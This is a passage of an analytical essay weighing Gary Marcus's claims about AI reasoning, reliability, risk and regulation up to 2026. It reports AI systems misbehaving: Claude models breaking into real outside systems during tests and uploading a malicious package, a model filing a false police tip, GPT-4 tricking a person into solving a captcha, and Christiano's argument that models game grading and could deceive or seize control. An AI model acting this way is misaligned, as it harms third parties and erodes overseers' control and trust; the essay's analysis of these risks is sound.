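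The models solved the small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Marcus saw this as a larger-scale case of his old argument about copying numbers, since a rule over variables works as well for ten discs as for three. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he pointed out that Herbert Simon had solved the puzzle with AI in 1957.

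Critics soon found faults in the Apple study's design. Alex Lawsen, in a reply written with Claude, noted that the full list of moves for a large Tower of Hanoi can exceed a model's output limit. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and the Apple team had marked the models wrong for not finding one. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves instead of the moves themselves, models could write it. A later study by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues left out the impossible river crossings, and the models easily solved very large versions of the solvable ones. But they still failed the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, which takes only 255 moves.

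Marcus himself raised the objection that ordinary people would also lose track of a long Tower of Hanoi. One of the researchers replied that the models' written reasoning did not look logical, whatever people's limits are. Marcus still calls the Apple paper "unfairly maligned" in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. The Tower of Hanoi result does seem to hold for the models of 2025, but the collapse mostly shows that they could not carry out a long procedure step by step without a mistake. A model that writes a correct program has found the rule, and an ordinary computer can follow it.

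### Reliability in 2026

The claim that models cannot reason became harder to defend. In March 2026, the computer scientist Donald Knuth learned that Claude had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks, and wrote, "It seems that I'll have to revise my opinions" (Willison, 2026). In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply to such news that success at particular tasks, even open problems in mathematics, is not general intelligence.

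That shifts the argument from what models can do to how reliably they do it, and a model that is right nearly every time can still be unreliable.

If a model has an independent 2% chance of getting an easy question wrong, it will answer ten in a row correctly only about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). Alexander and Marcus could both be right about such a model, since it would seldom make an embarrassing error but a determined tester would still find some.

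Unreliability matters most in driverless cars, which Marcus had used as an example since 2016, when he said they were terrific in clear weather in Palo Alto but had difficulty in snow or rain. In his letter to Musk, he guaranteed that Tesla would not ship a car that could drive itself anywhere, in any conditions, in 2022 or 2023, and he was right. By 2025 Waymo was carrying passengers without drivers in several American cities, even in rain, but most of those cities were warm, and it was still testing its cars for regular service in snow. Snow was therefore still a problem nine years after Marcus described it, though he was too pessimistic if he thought driverless taxis would require common sense.

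### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A known formula estimates how many primes there are below any number x, and the hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than √x. For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million, and the formula gives about 78,628. The error is about 130, well below √x, which is 1,000.

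The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. It has no accompanying paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A day later the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, its library of existing mathematics, confirmed that the proof is correct. According to Torres, they checked that it proves the hypothesis as it was already stated in Mathlib, and ran it through several independently written checkers in case Lean itself had a bug.

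Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but saw it as support for his position. Alpöge had guided Claude for months, and they relied on Lean, a symbolic system, and on Mathlib, which many people had spent years building by hand. Mathematics is also unusual because a computer can check the answers, which is rarely possible in medicine or business. Marcus compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which was astonishing but didn't generalize to much else.

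Claude has a larger part in Alpöge's own account, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge thought of combining two techniques that worked on a much simpler problem, and found the right setting to try them in. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The argument needed a chain of a certain mathematical operation, and Claude proposed a length of √X, which Alpöge expected to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

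Human guidance clearly mattered, but it is a weak defence of Marcus's 2022 remarks to Carroll about the lack of progress in reasoning, because Claude's suggestions were themselves reasoning of a very high order. AI also does not always need months of help. Torres notes that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt.

The symbolic checker gives Marcus a better argument, though the division of labour is the reverse of that in the Rubik's cube robot. Here a neural network and a mathematician came up with the solution, and Lean, a symbolic program, only checked it. Hardly anyone would have reason to trust a proof of this length without Lean, and Marcus had listed formal verification among the advantages of symbols in his 2022 essay.

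Marcus's point about checkable answers is his strongest. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who regards the proof as an alarming sign of how fast AI is advancing, expects the methods to carry over to "anything you can definitely test". They disagree about how much that covers, because Marcus is thinking of biology, business and robotics, where tests are slow or vague, and Yudkowsky is thinking of AI research, where tests are often quick.

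Singal (2026) reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who "Debunked" The Claude-Alpöge Riemann Proof* that Marcus also amplified a mistaken claim to have refuted the proof.

### What counts as a hybrid now

Marcus had claimed a similar victory in April 2026, after the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, leaked. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he pointed to a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points of ordinary if-then rules. He concluded that the agent "is neurosymbolic" and that this, rather than scaling, made it better.

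The leak shows that Anthropic did not leave everything to the language model, but it doesn't show how much the rules contribute. To find that out, someone would have to compare the current system with the same rules on an older model, and with simpler rules on the same model. Fowler credits the jump in late 2025 to both the rules and the model, but describes a new model as the decisive change for programming.

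The word "hybrid" may also become too broad to mean much. Browning and LeCun had already dismissed as "semantics" the question of whether the code needed to run a network makes it a hybrid. Marcus means something more substantial, since an agent's rules and tools handle part of the task. But if a network counts as a hybrid both when it uses a symbolic tool and when it learns to manipulate symbols by itself, almost any AI that reasons well will confirm his theory.

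Marcus defended a riskier and more interesting version of the claim to Carroll. He argued that networks trained on words would not learn to reason well, and that people would have to supply much of the missing structure, such as knowledge of space, time and causality. Anthropic's if-then rules are not knowledge of that kind. Mathlib is closer, because people wrote it by hand in logical form, much as Lenat's team did with Cyc, but it covers only mathematics. Language models now handle questions about kettles and grape juice far better than GPT-3 did, though nobody wrote down the rules for them.

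## Trust, AI risk and regulation, 2022 to 2026

Marcus told Carroll that whether an AI system is good enough depends on how much harm its mistakes do. A photo app that mislabels a picture does little harm, but if the police use similar technology to identify suspects, a mistake can put an innocent person in jail. He also recalled a Chinese traffic system that recorded a woman as an offender because her face was on the side of a moving bus.

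Scanning large numbers of people makes this worse. Suppose a camera wrongly matches one face in 1,000 to someone on a wanted list. If 50,000 people walk past it in a day, the police get about 50 false matches.

Marcus grouped driving and suicide prevention with policing. He said a simple chatbot can make people feel better some of the time, but that isn't good enough when a life depends on it. *Rebooting AI* had offered common sense as the main way to make machines reliable. In the interview, he added that machines would also need values, and that nobody knew how to supply them.

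### Programming "don't do harm"

Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey a law against harming people. Marcus thought nobody could write that law into a real machine. A network can learn to recognise dogs from pictures of dogs, but no collection of pictures conveys what harm is. Fixed rules wouldn't be enough either, because a machine would still have to learn from examples how they apply. He mentioned the film *Chappie*, in which a robot has learned that it mustn't kill people, so a criminal tells it that hurting them is fine.

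Marcus used GPT-3's toxic language as his real-world example. It had learned from "the worst of Reddit", and he said that DeepMind had put 10 or 20 people on the problem and "came up dry". He thought no patch would work, because nobody could query GPT-3 about whether a remark was abusive. In Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), he had said more bluntly that the toxicity problem "is never going to be solved".

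OpenAI had announced a partial solution on 27 January 2022, less than three weeks before Carroll released the episode. This was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human ratings. People compare several answers to the same prompt, and a second network learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. Under the usual formula, a one-point lead means a 73% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer. The developers then adjust the language model's weights so that its answers score higher. OpenAI used the same approach to train ChatGPT.

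*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer, but that its answers were more toxic than GPT-3's when the prompt asked for something toxic. The training seems to have made the model better at doing what users wanted, which is not the same as giving it values.

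Later chatbots improved a great deal, so Marcus's prediction that nobody could fix the problem was wrong. He more or less conceded the improvement in July 2025, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, after Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had been praising Hitler and describing sexual violence. Marcus wrote that such output wasn't inevitable in a language model, and that most of the other big models didn't produce it unless someone worked hard to provoke them.

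His doubts about how deep the fix goes have held up better. He took xAI's account of the Grok episode to mean that about three tiny changes had produced huge, unforeseen effects, and concluded that the company was working by trial and error.

Two documents from Anthropic give better evidence because they describe deliberate attempts to do this well. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) describes training older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

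In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

This is close to Marcus's old complaint about extrapolation, though it concerns good conduct rather than copying digits. But the successful experiments also count against his claim to Carroll that nobody could specify values in terms a learning system would understand. Kutasov and colleagues used advice, stories and explanations in ordinary English, without first defining harm in logic, and some of the lesson carried over to quite different situations.

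### Mediocre AI with wide access

In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Marcus set out the argument that has guided his views on risk ever since. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he objected to equating the dangers of AI with those of superintelligence. His immediate worry was what he called "Mediocre AI", meaning unreliable systems that huge numbers of people nevertheless use and that have access to other software and to the world.

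In Marcus's view, the most important variable is power, which often comes down to access. A person of modest intelligence who had the nuclear codes could destroy the world. He pointed to Adept, a start-up that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software, and to a test in which GPT-4 tricked a person into solving a captcha, the puzzle websites use to keep bots out. He expected criminals and terrorists to exploit such systems. In Calcalist's *Gary Marcus* (2023), he also predicted "a whole bunch of security holes" from bots that write code without understanding security.

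Three years later there were real cases to compare with this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) described four in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to conceal anything. CNN and *The Indian Express* reported that models from Meta and Google had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

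Access mattered here, as Marcus said it would. Without the configuration mistake, the same behaviour would have harmed nobody. The models did not break into the companies out of malice. A sensible person who noticed signs that a target was real would have stopped to check.

The word "mediocre" fits much less well. Few people have the skills to break into a company's network, and GPT-3 could not have done it however much access it had. Capability and access multiply each other's effects, because the damage a system can do with a given level of access depends on its abilities. Marcus is right that a system doesn't have to be superintelligent to be dangerous, but his essay understates how much more dangerous the same carelessness becomes with a more capable system.

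A smaller incident is closer to what he had in mind. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, used a public web form to submit a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam, but according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

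By October 2026 Marcus thought the harms might outweigh the benefits. *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* lists non-consensual deepfake pornography, phishing, disinformation, surveillance and a wave of hacks that some people had named "Black October". He admits that the effects on employment had been more modest than some people expected. He had warned about many of these harms, but the piece does not try to measure them against the benefits. Its evidence on benefits is mostly one economist's view that many of them had failed to appear, plus a remark that some of Marcus's friends find AI useful for coding.

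### How likely is catastrophe?

Carroll asked whether Marcus shared the worry that AI might take over. Marcus said he did not in the short term, because the systems had no motive and were "frankly dumb". He pointed out that Go is a game about territory, but getting better at it had not made any program want territory in the real world. He thought takeover might become an issue within 100 years, so he was glad that a few people were thinking about it, but it was "not an urgent need".

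A year later he was more worried. *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* mentions a 1% figure he had posted on Twitter, but calls it just a thought experiment and says nobody knows the real probability. In June 2023 he said he was not that concerned about extinction "at least for now", because the scenarios were not concrete, as Jammot (2023) reported in *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*. In May 2025 he debated the podcaster Liron Shapira on whether the chance of doom is about 50% or less than 1%, according to the listing for *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira*.

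Two months after that debate he raised his estimate of the chance of human extinction to "maybe 3%". He was frightened that a reckless and very powerful person might spread poorly controlled AI through a worldwide fleet of robots, and he named Musk as someone who fitted that description. He had not become more impressed by the models. At the launch of Grok 4, Musk had said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it.

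Marcus has raised his estimate of the risk and feels more urgency about it, but he still thinks the danger comes mainly from people. He also separates catastrophe from extinction. Even before he raised his estimate, he considered a catastrophe likely but extinction much less so, because people are resourceful, genetically diverse and spread across the planet. In *Sam Altman says trust me* (September 2026), he added that if AI misuse ever caused something as bad as Covid-19, at least 85% of the world would support shutting down data centres or even bombing them.

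With about 8 billion people alive, a 3 percent chance of human extinction amounts to 240 million expected deaths. Marcus can therefore find the usual extinction stories far-fetched and still have good reason to want precautions.

Others put the risk far higher and attribute it to the machines' growing capability. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human ratings, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, which Forbes Australia covered in *'Sock puppets'*. Christiano sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He argues that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) is also alarmed but less definite, writing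 in *AI #195* that AI capable of overthrowing governments might arrive within a year if trends continue, but also might not.

Christiano's argument directly answers the point about motive. If training has taught a system to get a high score by whatever works, it may take control of computers or deceive people because that helps with the task, even if it doesn't want territory or dislike anyone. The incidents during testing are mild examples of taking control of computers, since the models broke into real systems because they were trying to complete an exercise. They fall far short of a takeover, and Anthropic's finding that the models hid nothing is somewhat reassuring.

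Marcus replied to this view in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (September 2026), after Jacob Coxon, a former engineer at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned on television that humanity might not survive the next five years. Marcus does not believe that machines are trying to take over or will do so soon, though he expects superintelligence eventually. He mainly objects that even a hostile superintelligence would need a way to kill everybody, and that nobody has convincingly explained how it would. He also accuses "Doomers" of making AI companies richer, because investors put in billions more each time they hear that the technology could end the world.

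The objection about method is a fair criticism of books that describe extinction in detail, but it doesn't apply to Christiano's claim, which is about takeover. An AI could take control of governments or armies without killing everyone. The accusation about investors is plausible, but Marcus offers no evidence that fear of extinction attracted the money rather than, say, the prospect of profit.

One of the two reasons Marcus gave Carroll, that AI is "frankly dumb", is no longer true of the best models. The other concerned motive, and the evidence on that is still thin on both sides. His remark that the problem wasn't urgent now looks mistaken, and he has in effect withdrawn it. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, he says he would bet a lot on diminishing returns from language models but "wouldn't bet the entire species on it". He argues that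 even a 5% chance that he is wrong is reason enough to start preparing immediately.

### From a CERN to an agency

Marcus's only large proposal to Carroll was for research. Carroll wanted to end on an optimistic note, so he asked what would happen if everyone took Marcus's advice. Marcus suggested a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory that many countries fund together. He wanted everyone to work on one problem, since people with a large pot of money otherwise tend to pursue their own projects. He chose building an AI that could read and understand the medical literature, then propose experiments and new solutions. Rival companies instead did most of the work on machines that read, with little of the coordination he wanted.

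By spring 2023 Marcus was asking for rules. In March he signed an open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,000 people signed it, including Musk, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). Marcus did not sign a shorter statement about "the risk of extinction" that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and others put out at the end of May.

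In April he and Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, called in *The Economist* for an international agency for AI. He made the same case that month in a TED talk, *The urgent risks of runaway AI*, where he asked for a global non-profit body. On 16 May he testified beside Altman before a Senate subcommittee. His main proposals were:

- a safety review before a system's wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration carries out for drugs
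- an agency that keeps watching systems after their release and can recall them
- public money for research on AI safety, including systems that can reason about what they are doing
- eventually, an international laboratory like CERN, devoted this time to AI safety instead of medicine

He had told Carroll that no single policy would suit all AI, because AI is many tools with different strengths. The comparison with drugs partly addresses this, since a regulator approves each drug for particular uses. But a chatbot has no fixed set of uses, so a review before release would probably miss failures like that of the robot in *Rebooting AI* that saws up the couch. By his own reasoning, then, the power to monitor and recall systems is the more important half of the plan.

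*Taming Silicon Valley* (2024) presents the case to the public. It makes eleven demands, including privacy, rights over one's data, transparency, legal liability for harm and several layers of independent oversight, and raises the idea of boycotting companies that refuse.

### Self-regulation and its critics

After Coxon resigned from Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for leading companies to slow down. In September 2026, President Trump rejected greater oversight, according to PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026). Later that month, he signed an agreement that sets out voluntary steps and largely lets the companies police themselves, Izaguirre (2026) reports in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*.

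On 29 September, the day technology executives met Trump, Marcus gave the interview in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). In *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, Moriarty (2026) reports that less than a week later Marcus told Fox Business that AI would cost lives and that the White House's safety frameworks were insufficient.

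In *Sam Altman says trust me*, Marcus had explained why he distrusts the companies. He wrote that OpenAI needs money and had released GPT-6 Astra even though it was harder to monitor than its predecessor. He compared self-regulation to letting cigarette companies make their own safety decisions. He preferred a framework from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, first published in 2023, under which an independent body would license advanced AI and companies would be legally liable for harm. He considered Senator Bernie Sanders's rival proposal overbearing.

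Trump's main argument against regulation is that the United States must not lose its lead over China. Marcus's answer is a global treaty, which would remove the problem if China signed and complied with it. He says less about the period before such a treaty, when strict rules in one country could slow that country alone.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, makes a different objection. He called the legislation that Amodei proposed in November 2026 "regulatory capture", which means that an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside laboratories and let the government block risky training. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, considers its most novel part to be a "speed limit" on AI that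 builds the next AI. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build its successor. Such rules could favour a rich laboratory, which can afford outside tests and a three-month wait, over a small competitor that may not be able to.

Marcus had given the senators much the same warning in 2023, when he said that badly designed rules could keep out small companies while changing little. The risk is real, but that alone doesn't make the plan bad. The waiting period would first affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. The voluntary agreement leaves those companies with even more control over the rules they follow.

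Marcus wants independent evaluators, and PBS News Hour Classroom's *Should AI companies be allowed to 'self-regulate'?* (2026) discusses this demand in its lesson on his interview. Companies would find it harder to capture evaluators they neither choose nor pay. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), California's proposals of November 2026 include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for laboratories.
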